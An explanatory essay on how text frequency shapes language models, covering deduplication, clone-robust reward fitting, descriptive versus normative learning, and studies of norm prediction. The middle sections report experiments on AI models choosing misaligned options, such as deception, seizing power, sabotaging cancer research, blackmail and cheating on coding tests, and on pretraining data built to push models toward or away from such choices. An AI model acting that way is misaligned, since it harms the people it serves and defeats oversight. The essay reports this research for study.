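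This method misses pages that differ by only a few words. C4 had many flight advertisements that were identical except for the cities and dates. To find near copies, the researchers broke each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either document.

Calculating *s* for every pair would take far too long, so they estimated it with a technique called MinHash. A computer gives every sequence a random-looking number and records the smallest number in each document. Every sequence in the two documents has the same chance of getting the smallest number, so their minimums match with probability *s*. The researchers used 9,000 such values per document, in 450 groups of 20, and flagged a pair if all 20 values matched in at least one group. The probability of this is

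1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰,

which rises steeply:

| Similarity of the two documents | Chance of flagging them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 99.5% |

They then compared the flagged pairs directly and counted two documents as near copies if few enough changes would turn one into the other. About 3% of the documents in C4 were near copies of others, and one cluster contained 250,933 documents. In RealNews, a corpus of news articles, the share was almost 14%. The creators of both corpora had already tried to remove duplicates.

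To measure the effect on language models, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without the copies. They had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. When the model was trained on the original corpus, more than 1% of its output was copied word for word from the training data in passages of at least 50 tokens. Removing exact or near copies cut this about tenfold, and the models predicted new text as well as before or better. Given the start of a document that had copies in the corpus, the original model reproduced the rest almost exactly more than 40% of the time. Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, later found that models were more likely to reproduce a passage the more often it appeared in their training data.

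Much of the duplicated text came from software filling in templates. Other copies exist because someone chose to make them. Several newspapers may print the same agency report because their editors think it worth printing. A person who quotes a proverb usually agrees with it, and people copy a software license into thousands of projects because they want its terms to apply or because the law requires it. One way to distinguish the two kinds of copy is to ask whether the copy would still exist if the person or program making it had ignored the content. The flight advertisements would still exist, unlike the quoted proverb. Even a deliberate copy doesn't always show agreement, since people sometimes quote a line to make fun of it.

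Deduplication doesn't make this distinction. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that they treated all memorized text as a problem, including text that a model perhaps ought to remember, such as a public figure's words. Whether repeated text survives depends largely on its length. A six-word proverb is far below the 50-token threshold, so the exact method leaves all its copies alone. The same method would remove nearly all copies of a long prayer, even if thousands of people had chosen to post it. It can also remove a repeated attribution and leave the text it belongs to.

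Developers of newer corpora still remove copies, but removing as many as possible isn't always best. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe building FineWeb, a public corpus, from 96 snapshots of the web. When they removed near copies across all the snapshots, models trained on the remaining text were hardly better than models trained without this step. Removing copies only within each snapshot worked better. In one of the oldest snapshots, the tenth of the text that survived removal across all snapshots was worse training data than the nine tenths that had been removed. The surviving text included a lot of advertising and lists of keywords.

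If a page appears in many snapshots, somebody has kept it online for years, which may be a weak sign that people value it. Spam often disappears before the next snapshot, so it looks unique. But Penedo and colleagues judged quality by how well the trained models did on benchmarks, not by whether anyone approved of the text.

### Copied answers in ratings

Copies can distort ratings too, even when every rater answers honestly. Suppose raters compare three chatbot answers two at a time. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 55% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Preferences can form a cycle like this even if each rater ranks the answers consistently, as long as the raters disagree with each other.

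One way to rank the answers is by average win rate, counting each answer as tied with itself. Now add an exact copy of B to the set:

| Answer | Average win rate with A, B and C | After adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.40)/3 = 0.500 | (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.40)/4 = 0.525 |
| B | (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.55)/3 = 0.483 | (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.55)/4 = 0.488 |
| C | (0.60 + 0.45 + 0.50)/3 = 0.517 | (0.60 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.50)/4 = 0.500 |

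A has replaced C in first place, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each with B twice helps A, which usually beats B, and hurts C, which usually loses to it.

This matters for post-training because the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks answers in the same order as their average win rates. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the fitted reward *r* of each answer satisfies

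average win rate in the data = *c* · *r* + average win rate that the rewards predict,

where *c* is the strength of a penalty that keeps rewards from growing too large. Both terms on the right increase with *r*, so an answer with a higher win rate must get a higher reward. If one set of rewards could explain all the raters' choices, the order wouldn't depend on copies, because the better answer would do better against every opponent. The trouble starts when raters disagree in ways that no single set of rewards can fit.

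Procaccia and colleagues solve this by weighting each answer. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They then multiply each comparison by the weights of the two answers in it. For example, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) reduces the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The near copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025, so their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original's 0.375.

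If A, B and C start with equal weights, B and its exact copy get one sixth each, and A and C keep one third each. The weighted win rates are then the same as before the copy, so C stays first. Procaccia and colleagues proved that near copies also have little effect on the rewards if they are close enough to the original. The proof assumes that each person values nearby answers about equally. That assumption may fail for two medical answers that differ only in the dose, if the method for placing answers in the space puts them side by side.

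The researchers tested the method with descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated the raters. The researchers instructed 40% of the simulated raters to like romance strongly, art mildly and food not at all. Another 30% liked food best, then romance, then art, and the last 30% liked art best, then food, then romance. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard method gave romance the highest average reward. In a second dataset, descriptions could also focus on restaurants, which are nearly the same topic as food. The standard method then gave art the highest average reward.

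The simulated raters' tastes explain the switch. If they follow their instructions, 70% prefer art to food, but only 40% prefer romance to food, so extra descriptions of food help art and hurt romance. With the weighted method, the rewards hardly changed and romance stayed first. Procaccia and colleagues designed the example to show the problem, and they note that it can't be used to estimate how often near copies occur in real rating data. Developers often ask raters to compare answers that a language model wrote, so a chatbot that tends to give the same kind of answer could produce near copies without anyone intending it.

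## How does frequency in pretraining text shape a language model?

During pretraining, a language model predicts what comes next in a text, and its predictions are best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains the words "She dropped the wrapper" 1,000 times, followed by "on the ground" 700 times and "in the bin" 300 times. The model gives "on the ground" a probability *p* and "in the bin" the rest. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever actually came next. The average over the 1,000 cases is

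−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*).

This is lowest where 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.7 and an average loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.69 if the model gives the two endings equal probability, and to 1.64 if it gives the bin 90%.

The same holds for any number of possible endings. If *q*(*w*) is the share of cases in which *w* comes next, and *p*(*w*) is the model's probability for it, then

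average loss = −Σ *q*(*w*) ln *p*(*w*) = −Σ *q*(*w*) ln *q*(*w*) + KL(*q*, *p*).

The first term on the right depends only on the text, so training can reduce only the second. The second term is the KL divergence, which developers also use to keep a post-trained model close to its reference model. It is zero when *p* equals *q*, but real models don't reach zero because most long passages occur only once, so a model has to estimate *q* from similar passages.

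### Depicting and approving

These formulas don't account for what the writers thought of littering, so a confession, a complaint and a boast about dropping a wrapper on the ground all raise *p* by the same amount. The 700 cases may also outnumber the 300 only because of reporting bias.

A text can depict a behavior, express approval of it, or do both, and a model learns how often each happens. Suppose that in 1,000 passages where someone drops a wrapper, it lands on the ground in 700, and 600 of those go on to criticize the litterer. The model should learn to expect criticism six times out of seven after a description of littering, which gives it fairly good information about what people approve of. But if someone asks it to continue "She dropped the wrapper", it will still put the wrapper on the ground 70% of the time, because that continuation depends on how often the passages describe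 littering, not on how often they criticize it.

Attitudes expressed earlier in the passage can also change the prediction. After "She hated litter, so she dropped the wrapper", "in the bin" is a much better guess.

### Which frequencies matter?

Researchers first studied frequency mainly as a source of errors. Razeghi and colleagues found that models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers common in their training text. Kandpal and colleagues found that models often failed on facts that appeared in few documents. McCoy and colleagues found that models did better when the correct answer was a common string of words.

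Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how much of a model's behavior simple statistics can explain. They used 1,418 snapshots, taken at different points in training, of models with up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each snapshot predicted words in ordinary sentences that weren't in its training text. The researchers then tried to reproduce those predictions from how common each word was, how often it followed the four words before it, and how close it was in meaning to the preceding words.

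At their peak early in training, these three measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the log probabilities, depending on the model. This was when overall word frequency influenced the predictions most. That share then fell as the models learned to use more of the context, but after the first few steps it never dropped below half. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the four preceding words justified. The unexplained variation could partly reflect what a model infers from the rest of the sentence, such as the speaker's opinion.

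Frequency also seems to affect how models store facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers. For some kinds of fact, one simple formula converts the numbers for any musician into the numbers for the right instrument. To test such a formula, the researchers used it to edit the model's numbers for Miles Davis and checked whether the model then predicted that he played the guitar.

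The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names in a fact appeared together in the training text, and less strongly with the frequency of each name by itself (0.66 and 0.59). In a model with 7 billion parameters, edits worked reliably once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. In a model with 1 billion, it took about 4,000. It didn't matter whether those appearances came early or late in training.

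Merullo and colleagues counted every passage that contained both names, including any that denied the connection between them. This shortcut is reasonable for facts about trumpets and capital cities, because most passages that mention both France and Paris are consistent with Paris being the capital. It would work less well for a behavior that people mention mainly to condemn.

A language model's choice between two ways of saying something seems to depend more on their relative frequency than on their raw counts. English speakers say "She donated the books to the library" but not "She donated the library the books", even though "She gave the library the books" is fine. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, further trained GPT-2, a small model, on sentences in which they varied how often ten verbs appeared in each form. Tripling how often the usual form appeared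 increased the model's preference for it by 0.73 bits per word, where one bit is a factor of two in probability. Making the two forms equally common reduced the preference by 0.43 bits. The change in preference correlated at 0.84 with the change in the usual form's share of the two, but at only 0.41 with the change in raw frequency.

Guo and colleagues also found that people's judgments of which sentences sound acceptable followed this share and hardly depended on how common the verb was overall. A relative count is therefore a decent guide to what people accept in grammar, probably because usage is a large part of what makes a sentence correct. The same reasoning doesn't apply to conduct, since littering is still wrong where it is more common than using a bin.

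### Text about misbehaving AI systems

People write a lot about AI systems that deceive their makers or refuse to be shut down. If a model learns how characters behave from how text depicts them, this writing might affect how the model behaves when told it is an AI. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data.

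Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion more in midtraining, a final stage of base-model training that uses longer and better documents. The four main versions were:

- **Unfiltered:** the researchers left the text as it was.
- **Filtered:** they removed documents that a blocklist flagged as being about AI or about sinister non-human minds. These made up 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
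- **Misaligned text added:** they added 5 billion tokens to the web text and 500 million to midtraining, about 1% of each. In these documents an AI faces a choice and takes the misaligned option, such as deceiving people or seizing power.
- **Aligned text added:** they added the same amount of text in which the AI takes the aligned option.

The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had language models write matching documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. These held-out questions test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in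 the added text.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also tried adding the text late, either during midtraining alone or in a short extra stage after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, with no special instructions about its character after post-training:

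| Version | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Aligned text added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Misaligned text added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned text added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
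| Misaligned text added after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |

Adding aligned text had a much larger effect than filtering, and most of that effect survived post-training. It also extended to the held-out questions, so the model hadn't simply memorized an answer for each situation. But those questions had the same format and concerned similar risks. The researchers also tried more general fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a cheerful AI companion, which worked much less well.

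The comparison with the unfiltered model is a little uncertain. Every question appeared with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model favored the first option more than the other models did, which may have pushed its score closer to 50%. The researchers also trained only one model per version, because each run was expensive, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

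### Does depiction act like approval?

The rest of the experiment fits poorly with the idea that a language model treats whatever its text depicts as something to do, though one could draw that conclusion from the 9% and the 51% alone.

The added documents showed what an AI chose and gave its reasons for that choice and for rejecting the alternative. Many of the aligned documents showed an AI considering a misaligned action and deciding against it, so the training data for that model also described misaligned actions. The two sets of documents differed in both the choice and the reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

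Training on 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned text left the rate on the held-out questions at 40%. If each depiction of a behavior made the model more likely to adopt it, that rate should have risen too. After post-training, the model trained on this text behaved better than the unfiltered one on both sets of questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behavior more easily if the model has already learned to recognize it, although they didn't test this directly.

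The results for text added late are less reassuring. Adding half a billion tokens of misaligned text in midtraining raised the held-out rate to 60%, though the other model had been trained on ten times as much during web training alone. The models trained on misaligned text late also remained worse than the unfiltered model after post-training. Misaligned text can therefore do lasting harm, but the amount of text does not reliably predict how much.

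In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on aligned documents was the most aligned and the copy trained on misaligned documents the least, as expected, but the gaps were smaller.

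The gaps mostly disappeared in tests that were less like the documents. On seven tests of chat behavior, both models trained on extra documents did at least as well as the one trained on neither set. On one of these tests, the misaligned documents led to better behavior than the aligned ones. On tests that involved carrying out tasks, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, the averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misbehavior may make the issue more salient to the model, regardless of what the AI in the text does. The models may also have become better at detecting that they were being tested.

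The added text seems to have taught the base models something more like a descriptive norm than an injunctive one. When someone tells a model that it is an AI, it predicts what an AI would do, and that prediction can change with the character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model sabotaged it more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model then relied less on the character it had learned in safety training and more on what it had read about AI systems in general.

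### The same actions for different reasons

The reasons that accompany a depicted action may help determine what a model learns from it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a model on documents explaining an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences. Although a count of cheese preferences would have been the same for both, the first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

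Kutasov and colleagues found something similar with more serious behavior. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI faced a temptation and didn't give in. The temptations closely resembled those in their tests, which included blackmail and framing someone for a crime. This training reduced the rate of misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses in which the AI also tended to discuss its ethics and values, and training on the best set of these reduced the rate to about 3%. The AI resisted temptation in both sets, so the frequency of good behavior can't explain the difference. The discussion of ethics and values may not explain all of it either, because the new responses may have been better in other ways too.

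Developers can also add an attitude to text that lacks one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) kept harmful documents in the corpus but inserted short first-person comments judging the documents against written principles.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, or it can pick the cheapest crew. One model was first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was always the cheapest. When the researchers later made the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

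They repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew won against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens because they were the only examples that could distinguish the two rules the dispatcher might have been following, and all of them favored the cheapest crew. The other 8,028 examples would have looked the same under either rule, so they were no evidence about which one it was. A learner that looked only at the dispatcher's assignments would be right to conclude that price came first, however many of them also complied with the charter.

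Describing good behavior also worked less well than demonstrating it. In another experiment, the researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the example assignments. Documents about the charter raised one model's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%. The improvement was smaller when the researchers replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying these clauses with general descriptions of dispatchers who complied with them.

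Baines and colleagues also questioned the two charter-trained models in ordinary conversation. The model that now usually chose the cheapest crew answered questions on the charter about as accurately as the other, and was about as likely to state a preference for following the rules over making a profit.

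## Do language models keep the common apart from the approved?

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and people themselves often mix up what is common with what is good. The word "normal" is an example. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 topics, such as how much television a person watches in a day. Some participants guessed the average amount for every topic, others gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave a normal amount. The table shows their mean answers for five of the topics:

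| Topic | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 35 | 68 | 52 |
| Share of students who cheat on an exam | 35% | 4% | 16% |
| Minutes a doctor is late for an appointment | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

People thought three hours of TV a day was normal, which is less than they thought people watch and more than they thought people should. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 topics. (Doctors' lateness was one of the exceptions.)

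If "normal" only meant what a typical person does, that could explain the TV figures but not the exercise figures. A few people who watch all day raise the average for TV, and a few who exercise a great deal would raise it for exercise, so the typical amount would be below the average in both cases. But people put the normal amount of exercise above the average.

Bear and Knobe also ran an experiment using an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". They showed 302 people 100 stagnars of different lengths, each graded on how well it worked, and randomly varied which length got the best grade. Participants then adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal stagnar or, in a comparison group, an average one. The normal stagnar was closer to the best-graded length but the average one wasn't, so people hadn't simply misremembered the lengths. The effect was modest, since the average and ideal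 lengths together explained only 15% of the variation in what people called normal.

A sentence such as "it's normal to check your phone at dinner" is partly a report of how often people do it and partly a judgment of whether it's all right. A model that learns from such sentences gets the two mixed together in its training data.

### Samples that drift toward the ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, looked for the same mixture in language models. They asked GPT-4 three separate questions about each of 500 topics. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the number of hours a person watches. They called the answer to the last question a sample. They reasoned that if samples reflected only how common each amount is, they should fall on either side of the average equally often. In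 the expanded 2025 version of the paper, 304 of 444 usable samples (68%) fell on the same side of the average as the ideal.

This result is weaker than it looks. The paper's first version used only 36 topics, with 24 samples on the ideal side, and many of those samples were close to 3 whatever the question was. For example, GPT-4 put the average at 2,400 calories a day and the ideal at 2,000, but gave a sample of 3.7. The expanded version still includes these figures in an appendix, along with a run on 40 topics with the randomness turned off. In that run, every sample was between 2 and 4, and 30 were exactly 3.

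A small fixed number can easily look like a drift toward the ideal, because GPT-4's ideal was often zero, as it was for lies, parking tickets and cheating in exams. In the run without randomness, the average and the ideal differed for 33 topics. A program that always answered 3 would have landed on the ideal's side of the average for 24 of them, or 73%. The 500 topics include many of the same questions, so this problem may have inflated the 68% as well. The paper's comparison with people used the 36 older samples, so the problem also undermines its finding of no correlation between GPT-4's drift and people's.

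Language models often favor certain numbers when asked to pick one at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10, and 97% of its answers were 7. GPT-4o also matched real survey results poorly when it answered 100 questions in the role of many different Americans, with an error of 0.46 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When they asked it to estimate the distribution of the public's answers, the error fell to 0.22. A model can therefore estimate fairly well how common something is even when its individual answers don't reflect it.

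Sivaprasad and colleagues' better evidence comes from an invented hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 the hours that 100 people supposedly spent glubbing, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. The hours averaged about 45. They then asked it to pick a sample number of hours and, separately, to state the average. They did this 100 times for each way of grading:

| Hours with the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of the samples it picked |
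|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Middle | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 got the average right every time, but its samples shifted toward the better grades. The direction of the shift depended on the grades, so a bias toward the number 3 can't explain it. With no grades or random grades, the samples didn't shift. Asking GPT-4 for the first number that came to mind, or telling it to make sure the sample followed the distribution, made little difference.

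Besides the grades, the prompts included another clue to the ideal, a statement that doctors recommended glubbing or warned of serious health risks. The warning may be why the drift was so much larger when low numbers were better. Some other models were less consistent. When low numbers had the best grades, samples from one of them, Mixtral, averaged 46.9, slightly farther from the ideal than the average was.

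People show a similar drift. Sivaprasad and colleagues based their test on an earlier experiment in which 1,200 people saw 100 graded amounts of "flubbing" and reported the first amount that came to mind. The model that best fit their answers was the same base-rate formula, which multiplies how common each amount was by the exponential of how good it was.

Post-training seems to strengthen the drift toward the ideal but not to create it. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared five base models from the Llama family with their post-trained versions on the 500 topics. In all five pairs, the post-trained version had more samples on the ideal side, and in one pair the share rose from 61% to 72%. But the largest base model was already at 73%. These percentages may have the same problem with small numbers, so they are only rough evidence of where the drift comes from.

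A model's ideals may also differ from people's. GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal share of high school students who drink underage, while the mean answer from people was 13.7%. Some of that gap comes from averaging, because the mean of people's answers is zero only if everyone answers zero.

A drift toward the ideal can do harm when someone needs a realistic estimate. Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 play a doctor and estimate recovery times from 35 lists of symptoms. In 26 cases, the estimate differed from the average GPT-4 gave separately in the direction of the ideal, which was usually a faster recovery. Several differences were small, such as 12 weeks against an average of 12.5, but a hospital that used such estimates to plan its beds could still have too few.

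### Predicting what people do

If post-training moves a model toward what people approve of, it might make the model worse at predicting what they do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games with several rounds. In some games, people split a sum of money, haggled over a price, or decided whether to trust a seller who might be lying. In others, they repeatedly chose between two options, such as cooperating with a partner or betraying them.

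The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game so far, then measured the probability it assigned to each possible decision. The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison. They left out pairs in which neither model predicted well or either one gave too little probability to the allowed answers. They also ran the test on games with only one round and on choices between two lotteries:

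| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Trusting a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81 | 13 |
| One-round two-option games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons on repeated games, while post-trained models won by about 4.1 to 1 on one-round games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. Within the repeated games, post-trained models led 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, but base models led 82 to 4 from the second round onward.

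Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that players who have a history with each other bluff, bear grudges and punish a partner who cheated them two rounds ago. Raters tend not to approve of such behavior, so training on their approval makes a model expect too little of it. In a single round, players have no earlier cheating to punish, and they act more as theory suggests they should. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to play a selfish person, hardly changed the results. Base models also stayed ahead when both models in a pair received prompts in the same format.

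The 235 comparisons are not fully independent, since 97 involve one family of models, Qwen. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, so the direction of the result seems reliable. The comparisons cover only models whose developers had released both versions, which excludes the leading commercial systems.

The experiment gives good evidence that post-training makes models worse at predicting people in repeated games, but much weaker evidence that approval is the reason. Post-training includes much besides ratings, such as practice at following instructions, and the researchers compared models only before and after the whole process. They also didn't measure which moves raters would approve of.

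The results for one-round games fit the approval explanation less well than they seem to. In these games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. But in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which we would hardly expect raters to prefer. Raters also seem to have little reason to approve or disapprove of someone's choice of lottery. "Normative" can mean either decent or rational, and a model could move toward one without the other. Shapira and colleagues suggest that textbook games are common in training text and that post-training may reinforce the textbook answers. If so, frequency would explain part of the result.

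The favorite-number problem may also explain part of the gap in the repeated games, but probably not the whole pattern. Jang and colleagues asked base models and their post-trained versions, in three families, to pick options at random in stated proportions. In all three families, the post-trained models did worse because they picked one option far too often. One of the families was Mistral, whose developers describe post-training on examples without human ratings, so this problem doesn't depend on approval. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will predict people badly when their behavior varies. But that should also hurt post-trained models on lotteries, where people's choices varied too and these models did better.

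### Predicting what people approve of

Language models are good at predicting approval within one country. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate these were, on a scale from 0 to 9, and asked models to estimate each scenario's average rating. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. Three later models, including GPT-5, were each more accurate than at least 96% of the participants.

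The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who were giving their own opinions rather than guessing the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus counts as inaccurate for having an unusual view. The models also made some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted that Americans would rate reading in church at 2.7, but they rated it 6.4.

This test measures what people approve of, not what they do. In one scenario, someone fiddles with a phone on a date, which a person can rate as rude and still do.

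The models did much worse at predicting how approval differs between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the average ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies, based on more than 25,000 people. The estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at telling which societies were more accepting of a given behavior. For a typical scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model.

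Asking in the local language helped a little. When the researchers didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their estimates for the United States, which were the second-closest match for the fourth. A designer who asks a model what "people" approve of may therefore get its estimate of what Americans approve of.

The models were best at distinguishing between societies' norms for kissing and flirting, and worst for ordinary behavior such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behavior. That would be another example of reporting bias, because the models would learn most about the norms that people discuss.

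Approval can differ within a country too. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) compared advice from four inexpensive, widely used models with the top-voted replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit forum about relationships. The models often recognized the same problems as the commenters but were less likely to tell people to act on them. On 153 of the posts, many about abuse or threats to safety, commenters largely agreed that the person should leave. The models recommended leaving about half as often as the top-voted replies to those posts.

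Van Nuenen selected those 153 posts because at least 70% of the substantial comments used language about leaving. This guaranteed a high human rate, so some of the gap would have appeared even if the models were only as cautious as the average commenter. The votes also measure only what one blunt online community approves of, not what most people would advise or whether anyone who asked for advice left their partner.

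None of these three studies compares a model's estimates of what people approve of with its estimates of what they do. To test whether a model keeps the two apart, researchers could ask it how many people use their phones on dates and how appropriate that is, then check the first answer against observation and the second against a survey. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked about both the average and the ideal, but they didn't check GPT-4's averages for real topics against statistics.

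### Ratings that favor familiar text

How common a behavior is can also influence whether people approve of it. Bear and Knobe suggest that what people see as normal may affect the moral norms they learn. Something similar may happen when people rate a chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favor familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. If so, frequency partly shapes the ratings that developers collect in the hope of correcting for it.

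The effect on a language model can be large. Suppose the score that raters give an answer *y* is its quality *s*(*y*) plus a bonus for familiarity:

*r*(*y*) = *s*(*y*) + α ln π_ref(*y*),

where π_ref(*y*) is the reference model's probability for the answer and α measures how much raters favor the familiar. Putting this score into the formula for post-training gives

ln π(*y*) = (1 + α/β) ln π_ref(*y*) + *s*(*y*)/β + constant.

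With no typicality bias (α = 0), training preserves the ratio between the reference model's probabilities for two equally good answers. If α equals β, training squares that ratio, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. For the two answers to end up equally common, the rarer one would then have to be better by 2β ln 9, or about 4.4β, which is twice as much as without the bias. A small α can matter a great deal if β is small too, because β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a weak penalty gives the ratings, including their mistakes, more influence.

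Raters can have good reasons to prefer a familiar answer. It may be easier to follow, and a common answer to a factual question is often the right one. To measure α, researchers therefore need pairs of answers to the same question that are equally good, but that differ in how probable a base model finds them. If raters still prefer the more probable answer, quality can't be the reason. Even then, it can be hard to separate familiarity from clarity, which most people would endorse as a reason to prefer an answer. (Raters also reward other things besides quality, such as flattery.)

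Typicality bias would help explain why post-trained models give the same answer so often, but it can't be the only cause. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They measured how far its picks were from the proportions they had asked for, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.44 after training on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Raters' preference for familiar text could directly affect only the stage that used pairs of answers, but the error also grew in the other two stages. A similar preference might have affected the example-answer stage indirectly, if the people who wrote or chose the examples also favored familiar answers.

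## What happens when a system follows what users do most?

Many online platforms decide what to show each user by predicting what that user will click, share or keep watching. Researchers call this engagement ranking. What people do affects what they are shown next, so a wrong inference from how often they do something can change how often they do it later.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that follows what users do most to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody takes the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a salad bowl instead, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted a refill.

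### One more video

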